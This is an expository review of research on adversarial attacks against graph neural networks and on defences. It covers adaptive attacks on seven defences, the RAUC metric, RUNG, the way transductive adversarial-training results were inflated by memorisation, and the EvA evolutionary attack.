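Researchers in image recognition had met the same problem earlier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner easily got around ten methods for detecting manipulated images. A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences and broke the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences deprived attackers of useful gradients without removing the underlying errors. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini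 and colleagues reported that even adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, are easy to get wrong. Adaptive attacks became the standard test for images, but Mujkanovic and colleagues found that almost nobody who proposed a defence for graphs had used them.

### Seven defences, tested again

To see how much this mattered, Mujkanovic and colleagues re-tested the seven defences already described. They had picked these from the 49 in their survey to cover the main types of mechanism, favouring highly cited papers with public code within each type. They chose all seven before running any experiment and reported the results for each, so the results are not limited to defences that failed.

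The datasets were Cora-ML, in a version with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, and Citeseer, with 2,110 nodes and 3,668 edges. Each experiment used five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Every defence was tested against evasion and poisoning attacks, both global and local. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks targeted 120 nodes per split, 20 from each of six degree groups, with a budget of up to 200% of the target's degree.

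Many defences did badly with their published hyperparameters, so Mujkanovic and colleagues searched for settings that improved accuracy under adaptive attack while keeping clean accuracy constant. This favoured the defences, whose designers had mostly tuned them against weaker attacks. The team also tuned the GCN in the same way, which removed the advantage that a new model gets from an untuned baseline. The search was not exhaustive and used only one split. It brought little improvement for GNNGuard, or for Soft-Median-GDC on Cora-ML.

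### Designing an adaptive attack

Their procedure for testing a defence has six steps:

1. Work out how the defence operates. A filter that deletes edges needs a different attack from an extra term in the training loss.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses. One can try graphs altered to fool similar models, or a brute-force search that tests every single edge flip near the target and keeps the most harmful one.
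3. Run a gradient-based attack on the defence itself, first a quick one such as FGA and then PGD. For poisoning, differentiate through the training run as Metattack does. The new attack Meta-PGD combines this with PGD, and unlike Metattack it can reverse its early choices.
4. Repair the gradients. If part of the defence has no usable gradient, replace that part with a smooth approximation during the search, or leave it out.
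5. Choose a suitable loss. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, can rise without any more nodes being wrong, so a loss based on the classification margin works better. In a global attack, the loss should also stop rewarding further damage to nodes that the model already misclassifies.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as the number of steps and the learning rate.

The tester uses the simplifications in step 4 only when searching for an attack, then runs the complete defence on the altered graph. A poor simplification can therefore weaken the attack but cannot make the defence look worse than it is.

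SVD-GCN is the clearest example of a defence for which transfer attacks give misleading results. Its designers noticed that Nettack mainly affects the small singular values of the adjacency matrix, so the defence keeps only the largest ones. This approximation removes most of the edges that Nettack adds, so they use up the attack's budget with little effect. SVD-GCN came second in Geisler and colleagues' table of defences under a transfer attack.

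An attacker who knows about the approximation would like to follow gradients through it, but these are very unstable, because a small change to the graph can greatly alter the singular vectors. Mujkanovic and colleagues found a way around this. Let $v_1,\dots,v_r$ be the eigenvectors that the defence keeps, and let $P=\sum_k v_kv_k^\top$ be the projection onto the space they span. Adding an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ moves row $i$ of the adjacency matrix along coordinate $j$, and the diagonal entry $P_{jj}$ measures how much of that movement survives the projection. They gave each possible edge a weight and used it to replace the low-rank approximation, LRA:

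$$W_{ij}=\frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2},\qquad \mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A)\approx \mathrm{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W.$$

Here $\delta A$ is the attacker's change and $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The right-hand side has simple gradients. If two nodes have diagonal entries of 0.9 and 0.7, an edge between them has weight 0.8 and keeps most of its effect, whereas an edge between two nodes with entries of 0.05 keeps almost none. The leading eigenvectors have only a few large entries, which tend to belong to high-degree nodes, and the successful attacks added edges to such nodes. On Cora-ML, a global attack that changed 2% of the edges pushed SVD-GCN's accuracy below 24%.

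The paper that introduced SVD-GCN had already tested it against an adaptive attack. The attack took the changes made by Nettack, replaced their largest singular components with components from the clean graph, and added the result to the adjacency matrix. It altered every entry by a fractional amount, which gave the attacker unusual freedom, yet the defence did not collapse. An attack described as adaptive is therefore not necessarily strong.

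Attacking the other defences took different methods. Jaccard-GCN required little more than restricting the search to edges that its filter keeps. These edges joined nodes of different classes as often as those in attacks on a GCN did, so sharing a few words is a poor sign that two papers belong to the same class. ProGNN was much harder to attack. At first, the altered graphs harmed it only if the attacker and the defender trained with the same random seed. Training several copies with different seeds and picking one at random for each step of the attack solved this problem. The attack also had to leave out ProGNN's low-rank term during the search and start from a graph that already fooled a GCN.

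### The envelope curve and RAUC

No single attack is strongest against every model at every budget, so Mujkanovic and colleagues ran many attacks on each defence, including some computed on other defences. They recorded the lowest accuracy at each budget and called the result the envelope curve. An attacker need not use the whole budget, so any attack found at a small budget also counts at larger ones, and the curve never rises as the budget grows.

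For global attacks, they summarise the curve as the relative area under the curve (RAUC). With $c(b)$ for the accuracy at budget $b$ and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ for the accuracy of the MLP,

$$\mathrm{RAUC}(c)=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db,$$

where $b_0$ is the budget at which the curve falls to the MLP's accuracy. They then rescale the area so that the MLP scores 0% and a model that is always right scores 100%. Local attacks defeat nearly every target within the largest budget, so for these they use the ordinary area under the curve.

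Here is an invented example with two attacks, three budgets and an MLP accuracy of 0.65.

| Budget (share of edges) | Accuracy under attack A | Accuracy under attack B | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 15% | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Straight lines join the points. The envelope loses 0.16 between budgets of 5% and 15%, so it reaches 0.65 at a budget of 10%, and $b_0=0.10$. The unnormalised area is a trapezium plus a triangle:

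$$0.05\times\frac{0.20+0.08}{2}+0.05\times\frac{0.08}{2}=0.007+0.002=0.009.$$

Running only attack B would have given an area of about 0.0123. Adding attack A lowers the estimate by 27%, although it changes only one of the three measured accuracies, from 0.78 to 0.73. The RAUC counts only accuracy above the MLP's, so modest losses of accuracy produce large percentage drops in the RAUC.

### What the attacks found

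Compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, the adaptive attacks reduced the area by 40% on average. The reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases. As the example shows, a 40% reduction in area does not mean that accuracy fell by 40 percentage points.

Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that published estimates of robustness are about 40% too optimistic. They reached this figure by comparing two kinds of attack in their own code and did not check each paper's numbers. But their transferred global attacks were probably stronger than usual, because at each budget the researchers used whichever of several attacks did the most damage to the GCN. A comparison with the original papers' attacks might well have shown a larger gap.

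Under global attack, almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others did about as well as it did. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than originally reported. Results also varied by dataset. GRAND, for example, did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora-ML.

Different defences also failed in different ways. Successful attacks on GNNGuard added edges between nodes with very similar features, which its similarity filter lets through. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, whereas attacks on the other models consisted almost entirely of added edges. When Mujkanovic and colleagues applied every global attack on Cora-ML to every model, the attack designed for a model harmed it most in 15 of 16 cases. A fixed attack therefore probably cannot replace attacks designed for each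 defence.

They found no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, although one appears in image recognition. Models with higher clean accuracy also had higher RAUC. This is partly because RAUC is the area under a curve that starts at the clean accuracy, which tends to give more accurate models a larger area. The comparison covers only seven defences and a GCN, so it is weak evidence about how much clean accuracy stronger defences might lose.

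### How far the result reaches

Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound is probably tightest for the GCN, because researchers have spent years refining attacks on it. A defence that scores lower than the GCN, even though the attack on it may be weaker, is very likely less robust. A higher score may only mean that nobody has yet found the right attack on that defence.

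This caution applies especially to Soft-Median-GDC. The brute-force search was often the strongest local attack, but Mujkanovic and colleagues did not run it on this defence because it would have taken too long. Geisler, who helped design Soft-Median-GDC, was also one of the two lead authors of the re-evaluation. But he and his colleagues had attacked their defence directly when they introduced it, which was rare. The new attacks still lowered their estimate of its robustness.

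Finding a first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN but three days for SVD-GCN. Attacks on ProGNN failed to carry over to a new random seed, and a less persistent team might have stopped there and concluded that ProGNN was robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that whoever proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it. The responsibility does belong with the proposers, but they also have the least incentive to find an attack that works.

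The study covers two small citation networks, mainly because most of the defences cannot handle larger graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues also ran one test on ogbn-arxiv, a citation network with 169,000 nodes, using a version of Jaccard-GCN they built to filter edges by the cosine similarity of continuous features. It gave some protection against a transferred attack, but did slightly worse than the GCN under an adaptive one. This result is consistent with the others, though it comes from one defence and one random seed.

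The selection also left out 13 of the 49 defences, ten because they use adversarial training (training a model on attacked graphs) and three because they did not fit any category. The attacks changed edges but not features. Highly cited defences are not a random sample, so the 40% figure should not be read as an estimate for the 42 defences that nobody re-tested. But almost all of the 49 papers used only non-adaptive attacks, so their results give little reason to expect that the untested defences would do better.

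### Attackers with less knowledge

A test that gives the attacker full knowledge of a model's parameters, training data and defences may be too pessimistic, because real attackers rarely have that knowledge. A bank, for example, does not publish its fraud detector.

In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a new defence called RUNG and many older models against both transferred and adaptive attacks. The table shows accuracy in per cent on Cora-ML after global evasion attacks that changed 20% of the edges.

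| Model | Clean graph | Attack transferred from a GCN | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| GCN | 85.0 | 62.1 | 60.9 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 83.7 | 68.4 | 60.0 |
| GRAND | 86.1 | 70.0 | 61.6 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 74.8 | 63.1 |
| Soft median | 85.0 | 73.0 | 69.5 |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 81.3 | 71.8 |

GNNGuard beats the GCN by nearly 13 points when the attacker knows only a GCN, but by two points when the attacker knows the defence. The objection is therefore partly right, because a user who can keep the choice of defence secret benefits from GNNGuard, and the transfer test measures that benefit.

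Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that transfer attacks matter for security, because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything. But they argue that a model which withstands a fully informed attacker is less likely to have weaknesses left for anyone else to find, so its users avoid an arms race. The table also supports this argument, since GNNGuard's accuracy falls below the MLP's once an attacker guesses that GNNGuard filters edges by similarity. Researchers with only transfer results could still make an honest claim, but they would have to say that the protection depends on the attacker not knowing how the defence works.

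### RUNG

The soft median, which kept a lead of almost nine points over the GCN in the table, also has some independent confirmation from the adaptive attacks run by Hou and colleagues. TWIRLS and ElasticGNN held up about as well in those tests. Hou and colleagues argue that this is because all three methods do roughly the same thing, despite their different architectures.

Many GNNs can be understood as smoothing, in which linked nodes' features move closer together. Let $y$ be the distance between the features of two linked nodes, adjusted for their degrees. A GCN in effect penalises $y^2$, so a very dissimilar neighbour pulls very hard. The three stronger models penalise something close to $y$, so a distant neighbour pulls no harder than a near one. But every false edge still pulls a little, and the errors build up as the attacker adds more. RUNG uses a penalty that stops growing at a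 threshold $\gamma$:

$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma}&\text{if } y<\gamma,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2}&\text{if } y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

Each layer then gives an edge a weight proportional to $\max(0,\,1/y-1/\gamma)$, where $y$ is the distance between the two nodes. With $\gamma=3$, this expression is 0.67 at a distance of 1, 0.17 at a distance of 2, and zero from a distance of 3, where the edge has no effect. The attacker must now look for false neighbours that resemble the target, and these do less harm.

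Applying the RAUC formula to the adaptive results on Cora-ML, which go up to a budget of 40% of the edges, gives an unnormalised area of 0.0125 for both the GCN and GNNGuard, 0.023 for the soft median and 0.030 for RUNG. On the much larger ogbn-arxiv, after a PR-BCD attack on 10% of the edges, accuracy was 61.2% for RUNG, 50.1% for the soft median and 41.8% for the GCN.

Local attacks on Cora-ML show that RUNG mostly avoids being misled by a heavily corrupted neighbourhood, but gains little from the true edges that remain. When the attacker could make as many changes as the target has edges, RUNG classified 70.7% of the targets correctly, compared with 46.7% for the soft median, 2.7% for the GCN and 72.6% for an MLP, which ignores edges. RUNG was ahead of the MLP at a budget of 20% of the degree, with 75.3%, and level with it at 50%. The differences from the MLP are small relative to the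 standard deviations of 5 to 11 points, whereas RUNG led the GCN by 68 points at the 100% budget.

These results come from RUNG's designers, Hou and colleagues, and nobody outside the group appears to have re-tested the model. One reason to trust the results is that the direct attack did more damage to RUNG than attacks transferred from any of the other models. If RUNG's gradients had been badly misleading, some transferred attack would probably have done more damage. There are also reasons for doubt. Hou and colleagues chose $\gamma$ and the strength of the smoothing for the best robustness that lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, but left the defence-specific settings of the other models at their published values, which Mujkanovic and colleagues had found were often poor. Mujkanovic and colleagues also advise attackers to relax hard cut-offs during the search, because edges beyond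 a cut-off give no gradient. RUNG has such a cut-off, but the description of the attack on it does not include that step.

RUNG also qualifies the finding that robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. A smaller $\gamma$ removes more edges, which helps under heavy attack but can slightly lower accuracy on the clean graph.

Hou and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on five further models that earlier work had described as robust: GARNET, HANG, NoisyGNN, EvenNet and GraphCON. With 20% of Cora-ML's edges changed, the models' accuracies ranged from 63.9% to 69.5%, compared with 60.9% for the GCN. These results are better than those of the seven earlier defences. But all the attacks used PGD, and a specialist who spent three days on one of these models, as the attack on SVD-GCN required, might lower its accuracy considerably.

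### Defences from 2024 to 2026

Some designers have since begun to attack their own defences. Most defences pick out false edges by a fixed property, such as low similarity, and adaptive attacks exploit this. *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead treats adversarial edges as out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike what the model normally sees, and trains detectors to recognise them. Li and colleagues also built adaptive attacks against this method, and report that it remained robust over more than 25,000 altered graphs. They also report a trade-off between how much harm an attack does and how well it escapes detection. If that trade-off holds for attacks other than theirs, it would be a better basis for a defence than a hand-picked property, but here too the evidence comes from the designers.

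*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) shows how a defence's gain can shrink as the attacker learns more. It uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to add labelled nodes and edges to the attacked graph, then trains an existing defence, SG-GSR, on the result. An edge-selection step inside the generator is meant to stop it from copying the attacker's edges.

Wang and colleagues tested RGDM with Metattack on four datasets, at a budget of 25% of the edges. In the first test, the attacker knew about the defence and attacked the final, enlarged graph. RGDM improved SG-GSR's accuracy by 2.3 to 3.9 points, a statistically significant gain on each dataset. In the second test, the attacker also differentiated through a smooth version of the edge-selection step, and the gain fell by about a fifth to a quarter, to between 1.7 and 3.2 points. For this second test, they report only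 mean accuracies, without standard deviations. They also do not claim that the attack differentiates through the diffusion model's whole sampling process, so an attack that did might reduce the gain further. Still, the modest remaining gain is better supported than the much larger ones that earlier papers reported from transfer attacks alone.

Other recent work uses the word "adaptive" for a weaker test. *GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) defends prompt tuning, which adapts a fixed, pretrained GNN to a new task by learning small additions to the node features. Its main adaptive experiment uses the altered graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues had published for attacking SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN. Each graph was designed to defeat one of those defences rather than GPromptShield, so the experiment tests only transfer attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues had warned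 against relying on their collection in this way. By their account, even SVD-GCN would partly pass a test on the graphs made for the other models.

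## Can a model look robust by remembering the clean graph?

Ten of the defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues left out of their re-evaluation use adversarial training. In image recognition, training on attacked data is one of the few defences that has remained effective, and several papers reported that it also helps GNNs. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found a flaw in that evidence that stronger attacks would not have exposed. The earlier papers had tested evasion attacks in a transductive setting, where the model sees the test nodes and their true edges during training, so it can pass the test by remembering the clean graph.

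### A defence that cannot lose

Let $G=(A,X)$ be the clean graph, $T$ the set of test nodes and $\Phi(G)$ the set of graphs within the attacker's budget. A model $f$ makes the following numbers of errors on the clean graph and under the worst allowed attack:

$$E(f)=\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf 1[f(G)_i\neq y_i],\qquad E_{\text{adv}}(f)=\max_{\tilde G\in\Phi(G)}\ \sum_{i\in T}\mathbf 1[f(\tilde G)_i\neq y_i].$$

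Proposition 1 of Gosch and colleagues states that one can turn any GNN $f$ into a model $\tilde f$ with

$$E(f)=E(\tilde f)=E_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f).$$

The proof constructs a model $\tilde f$ that saves a copy of the clean graph $G$ during training. At test time, $\tilde f$ discards whatever graph arrives and runs $f$ on the saved copy, so $\tilde f(\tilde G)=f(G)$ for every input graph $\tilde G$. Without an attack, $\tilde f$ makes the same predictions as $f$, so it loses no clean accuracy. An attack can't change these predictions because the altered graph never reaches $f$, so $\tilde f$ is also perfectly robust.

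This works because only the attacker changes the graph in a transductive evasion test. A model therefore loses nothing by rejecting every difference between the saved graph and the one it receives at test time.

By Proposition 2, no other model can do better. An attacker may leave the graph unchanged, so $E_{\text{adv}}(f)\ge E(f)$ for every model. The minimum number of errors under attack therefore cannot be lower than the minimum on the clean graph. The model with the fewest clean errors reaches this bound when it is given a saved copy of the clean graph, so the problem that adversarial training is meant to solve can be solved optimally without it.

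The construction fails for nodes that the model has not seen. In an inductive test, new nodes $I$ join the graph after training, and the quantity of interest is an expectation over the larger graphs $G'$ that could result:

$$\mathbb E_{(G',y')}\Big[\max_{\tilde G'\in\Phi(G')}\ \sum_{i\in I}\mathbf 1[f(\tilde G')_i\neq y'_i]\Big].$$

Suppose a new paper arrives with five citation links, two of which an attacker added. The saved graph doesn't include the paper, so the model can't use it to tell which three links are genuine. If the model ignored every link that was absent during training, it would have to classify the paper by its words alone, as an MLP does, and would lose accuracy even without an attack.

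### How self-training leaks the answers

No published defence literally stored the graph, so the propositions alone do not show that earlier results were wrong. Gosch and colleagues found a less obvious form of memory in a technique that often accompanied adversarial training.

Adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\tilde G\in\Phi(G)}\ \sum_{i\in L}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,y_i\big),$$

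where $L$ is the set of labelled nodes. In practice, each training step runs a short attack on the current model and then updates the weights on the attacked graph.

Self-training is a way to make a few labels go further. One trains a first model, with weights $\theta'$, on the clean graph and the true labels. Its predictions for the unlabelled nodes $U$ become pseudo-labels $\hat y_i=f_{\theta'}(G)_i$, and a second model then trains from scratch on all the nodes. The two techniques together give

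$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\tilde G\in\Phi(G)}\ \Big[\sum_{i\in L}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,y_i\big)+\sum_{i\in U}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,\hat y_i\big)\Big].$$

In the transductive setting, $U$ includes the test nodes. The second sum therefore trains the model to give each test node the label that the first model predicted from the clean graph, whatever the attacker has done to the edges. Only 140 of Cora's papers have true labels for training, and the rest get pseudo-labels. Most pseudo-labels are right, since an ordinary GCN classifies about four-fifths of Cora correctly.

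Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with adversarial training using PGD attacks on 10% of the edges, with self-training, and with both. Self-training alone produced most of the gain in robust accuracy, and adding adversarial training increased it only a little more. Adversarial training without self-training could even make the GCN less robust. The pattern was the same for other architectures, for training attacks on 5% of the edges, and on Citeseer. Gosch and colleagues conclude that self-training accounts for most of the gain that Xu, Chen and colleagues credited to adversarial training in 2019.

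### Near-perfect robustness without using the edges

A GCN can exploit the leaked answers only in part, because its architecture forces it to mix in the features of a node's neighbours. GPRGNN, an existing architecture, can learn how much to use them. It first applies an MLP to each node's own features, which gives a matrix $H$, and then computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,\hat A^{k}H\Big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

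The learned coefficient $\gamma_k$ sets the weight of information that has travelled $k$ steps along the edges. If $\gamma_0=1$ and the others are zero, the model is an MLP, and changing the edges cannot affect its predictions.

Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on pseudo-labels from the clean graph, against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contained. They tested it transductively with several attacks at the same budget. The most damaging attack lowered accuracy only from 82.0% to 80.6% on Cora, from 81.8% to 80.9% on Cora-ML and from 71.8% to 71.0% on Citeseer. A GCN trained the same way lost accuracy quickly.

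An accuracy of 82% is far too high for a model that has learned to classify Cora's papers from their words alone. Kipf and Welling's model scored 55.1% on Cora without edges, though on a different split. GPRGNN could ignore the edges at test time because it had memorised which pseudo-label went with which node's features, and the pseudo-labels already contained what the first model had learned from the edges. If a model's accuracy hardly changes when an attacker rewires the whole graph, yet stays well above that of an MLP trained without information about the clean edges, that information has probably leaked.

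### What survived on unseen nodes

Gosch and colleagues then repeated the comparison inductively, removing the validation and test nodes from the training graph and adding them back only for evaluation. Self-training was now harmless because the pseudo-labels covered no test nodes. All attacks were adaptive. For most datasets, the test set was a random 10% of the nodes, and training used 20 labelled nodes per class plus the remaining unlabelled ones.

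Adversarial training still helped, particularly with GPRGNN. The paper's main example uses Cora-ML and the LR-BCD attack, a variant of PR-BCD that also limits the changes at each node. The attack budget was 25% of the test nodes' edges. Accuracy fell from 82.5% to 48.5% for an ordinary GCN, a loss of 34.0 points, and from 83.3% to 74.4% for an adversarially trained GPRGNN, a loss of 8.9 points. The roughly fourfold improvement that the paper reports is the ratio of these losses.

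The comparison changes the architecture, self-training and adversarial training all at once. We can separate their effects using further results in the paper. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the same attack.

| Dataset | GCN | GPRGNN | GPRGNN with self-training | GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 48.5 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 74.4 |
| Cora | 47.9 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
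| Citeseer | 45.3 | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 |
| PubMed | 52.8 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 74.7 |

On Cora-ML, each change contributes about a third of the gain. Adversarial training adds 13 points on PubMed but only two on Cora, where the standard errors over three splits are about as large as the gain. It adds one to four points to a self-trained GCN on these datasets, which supports the argument that adversarial training needs an architecture that can adjust how it uses edges. On all four datasets, the final model's clean accuracy was at least as high as the ordinary GCN's.

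The gains also appeared outside homophilous citation networks. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, accuracy after the attack was 35.4% for the GCN, 49.7% for an ordinary GPRGNN and 62.8% for the adversarially trained one. On Squirrel, with duplicate pages removed, the figures were 15.8%, 28.4% and 33.8%, but the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy was about four points lower than the GCN's.

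Gosch and colleagues also compared their model with Soft-Median-GDC, which scored 65.5% on Cora-ML, 62.7% on Cora and 61.5% on Citeseer. The adversarially trained GPRGNN leads by seven to nine points, but it used self-training and Soft-Median-GDC did not. A self-trained GPRGNN without adversarial training matches or beats Soft-Median-GDC on all three datasets. It is unclear how much of the lead would remain if both defences used self-training.

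The evidence is weakest on the only large graph, ogbn-arxiv, where every training node has a label and self-training does not apply. Training GPRGNN on LR-BCD attacks with a 5% budget raised its accuracy after a 10% LR-BCD attack from 52.3% to 53.5%, but lowered its accuracy after a PR-BCD attack from 50.3% to 48.4%. APPNP, a similar model with fixed coefficients, gained more under LR-BCD, from 48.4% to 54.0%. Gosch and colleagues report a better result for GPRGNN with a training budget of 10%, which doubled the number of changes an attacker needed to push its accuracy below an MLP's.

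Because these accuracies are only upper bounds, Gosch and colleagues also computed certificates by randomised smoothing. This method runs a model on many randomly altered copies of a graph, takes a majority vote and calculates how many edge changes are guaranteed not to alter the result. On Citeseer, the smoothed version of the adversarially trained GPRGNN classified 69.1% of the test nodes correctly with a guarantee that adding any three edges would not change the prediction. The figure was 62.0% for Soft-Median-GDC and 1.7% for the GCN.

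The certificates confirm the ranking without relying on an attack, but they apply to the smoothed models, and the smoothing added heavy noise. It deleted each edge with probability 0.6 and added each absent edge with probability 0.01. In a graph of about 2,100 nodes, this gives each node about 20 random neighbours, although the average node has fewer than four real ones. A model that depends little on edges has a large advantage under such noise.

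Later attacks have lowered the estimated accuracy of adversarially trained models without removing their advantage over ordinary ones. On Cora-ML with a 10% budget, the attack in *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained GPRGNN to 56.6%, compared with 66.9% under PR-BCD. An ordinary GPRGNN fell to 42.2% under EvA. Newer defences have also outperformed the adversarially trained GPRGNN. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), it scored 48.5% against an adaptive PR-BCD attack with a 50% budget, the best result among existing methods. The paper's new method, which cleans the graph before classifying its nodes, scored 15.7 points higher.

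### When transductive tests are still legitimate

The memorisation argument does not apply to poisoning, because the model never sees a clean graph it could remember. A transductive poisoning test is sound as long as the defender receives nothing computed from the clean graph, such as pseudo-labels.

Access to the clean graph gives the defence an unfair advantage in transductive evasion tests, which undermines claims of robustness. These tests can still show that a model is fragile, because an attack that succeeds despite this advantage reveals a real weakness.

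If a graph is fixed and all its nodes are known in advance, an owner with a trustworthy copy can use that copy, as in Proposition 1, and does not need a robust GNN. Gosch and colleagues argue that robustness to evasion matters most when a graph also changes for legitimate reasons. For example, a payment network gains new accounts and transactions every day, so a fraud detector cannot treat every new edge as an attack. Testing on unseen nodes measures whether a model can use new information while resisting false information.

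Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier papers on adversarial training, all of which tested evasion transductively. Practice has only partly changed since then. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use inductive tests for their main results and cite the memorisation problem as the reason. *AuditVotes* (2025), which proposes a defence with certificates, also excludes validation and test nodes from the training graph. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) acknowledges that the transductive setup is flawed, but keeps it to follow earlier work and leaves the realistic version to future work.

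Studies were still using transductive evasion tests in 2026, including the large benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, October 2026) cites Gosch and colleagues on the fragility of GNN defences, yet tests a new form of adversarial training on the fixed Planetoid split. The method trains a GCN to give stable outputs when an attacker changes node features in the most damaging direction, calculated from a simplified model. It raised accuracy under the paper's own attack from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer.

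The training objective contains no pseudo-labels, so the leak that inflated the earlier results is absent here. But Proposition 1 covers changes to features as well as edges, and a model that had only saved Cora's original features would have kept its full clean accuracy of about 82% in the same test. It is not yet known whether the gains carry over to papers that were not in the GCN's training data.

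## When is an attack strong enough to support a robustness claim?

Testing on unseen nodes stops a model from scoring well through memorization, but the measured accuracy still depends on how well the attack searches for damaging changes. Until recently, the strongest general search was PR-BCD, which follows gradients, as PGD and Metattack do. In July 2025, Akhondzadeh and colleagues showed that a gradient-free search often finds far more damaging changes within the same budget.

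### What gradients miss

An edge is either present or absent, but a gradient attack gives each possible edge a weight between 0 and 1 and calculates how the loss responds to a tiny change in that weight. The attacker then has to add or remove the whole edge. A nonlinear network can respond differently to a large change than to a tiny one, and the effect of two changes together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

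Here is an invented example. Two edges are absent from a graph, with weights $w_1=w_2=0$, and the target's classification margin is

$$m=1+0.2\,(w_1+w_2)-4\max(0,\;w_1+w_2-1.5).$$

The maximum creates the same kind of kink as the usual nonlinearity in a GNN. Both slopes are +0.2 at the start, which suggests that adding either edge would make the prediction safer, and adding just one does raise the margin to 1.2. Adding both lowers it to $1+0.4-2=-0.6$, and the model misclassifies the target. An attack that follows the slope or tests one flip at a time can miss this pair because each edge on its own raises the margin.

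To find cases where the gradient mispredicts the effect of an edge flip, Akhondzadeh and colleagues flipped random edges at each node, singly and in pairs, and measured the loss of a GCN trained on Cora-ML. For every node, they found several flips that changed the loss in the opposite direction from the one the gradient predicted, and several pairs of flips that together had the opposite effect from the one they had separately. They don't report what share of flips behave this way, so the examples alone don't show how much damage gradient attacks miss.

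The loss can also weaken an attack. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so gradient-based attacks optimize a different loss. The margin-based loss in PR-BCD wastes less of the budget than cross-entropy, but it too is only a substitute for accuracy.

### How EvA searches

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) had already tried a genetic algorithm in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. Gradient attacks soon overtook it, and researchers largely stopped working on search. EvA, short for Evolutionary Attack, revives the idea with a better design:

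1. Create 1,024 candidates. Each is a random list of edge flips within the budget, and every flip involves at least one node under attack.
2. Apply each candidate to the graph, run the model and record its accuracy.
3. Pick parents by drawing two candidates at random and keeping the more damaging one. Splice the parents' lists together to make new candidates.
4. Replace about 1% of the flips with new random ones, aimed at nodes that the model still classifies correctly.
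5. Keep the best candidates and repeat, for 500 rounds in all.

This search takes about half a million evaluations of the model but uses only its predictions, so a defence cannot pass just because its gradients are unhelpful to an attacker. Someone testing their own model can run that many queries, but a real attacker often can't. The search also works for other goals. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used it against conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, and made the sets miss the true class more often than that probability allows.

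Most of EvA's improvement over the older genetic attack comes from using accuracy as the score. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, a basic version of the search left a GCN with 78.9% accuracy. Better-aimed random changes alone lowered that to 72.5%, scoring by accuracy alone lowered it to 54.0%, and the two together lowered it to 53.0%. But the score cannot explain all of EvA's lead over PR-BCD. EvA did nearly as well with a margin-based loss, so the search itself must also be better.

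### What EvA found

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested inductively and averaged results over five random splits, with 10% of the nodes each for training, validation and testing. They defined the budget as a share of the edges that touch test nodes, so a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows only about 80 edge flips. The table shows a GCN's accuracy in per cent, which was 81.1% on the clean graph.

| Budget | PR-BCD | EvA |
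|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| 5% | 66.5 | 53.0 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 42.0 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 35.4 |

Across all their experiments, Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA reduced accuracy by about 11 points more than the best earlier attack. A budget of about 5% was enough to bring many models below the MLP's accuracy, including some built to be robust. Soft-Median-GDC stayed above the MLP until the budget reached about 20%. This defence has now kept an advantage against transfer attacks, adaptive gradient attacks and EvA's gradient-free search, although EvA reduced its accuracy more than PR-BCD had.

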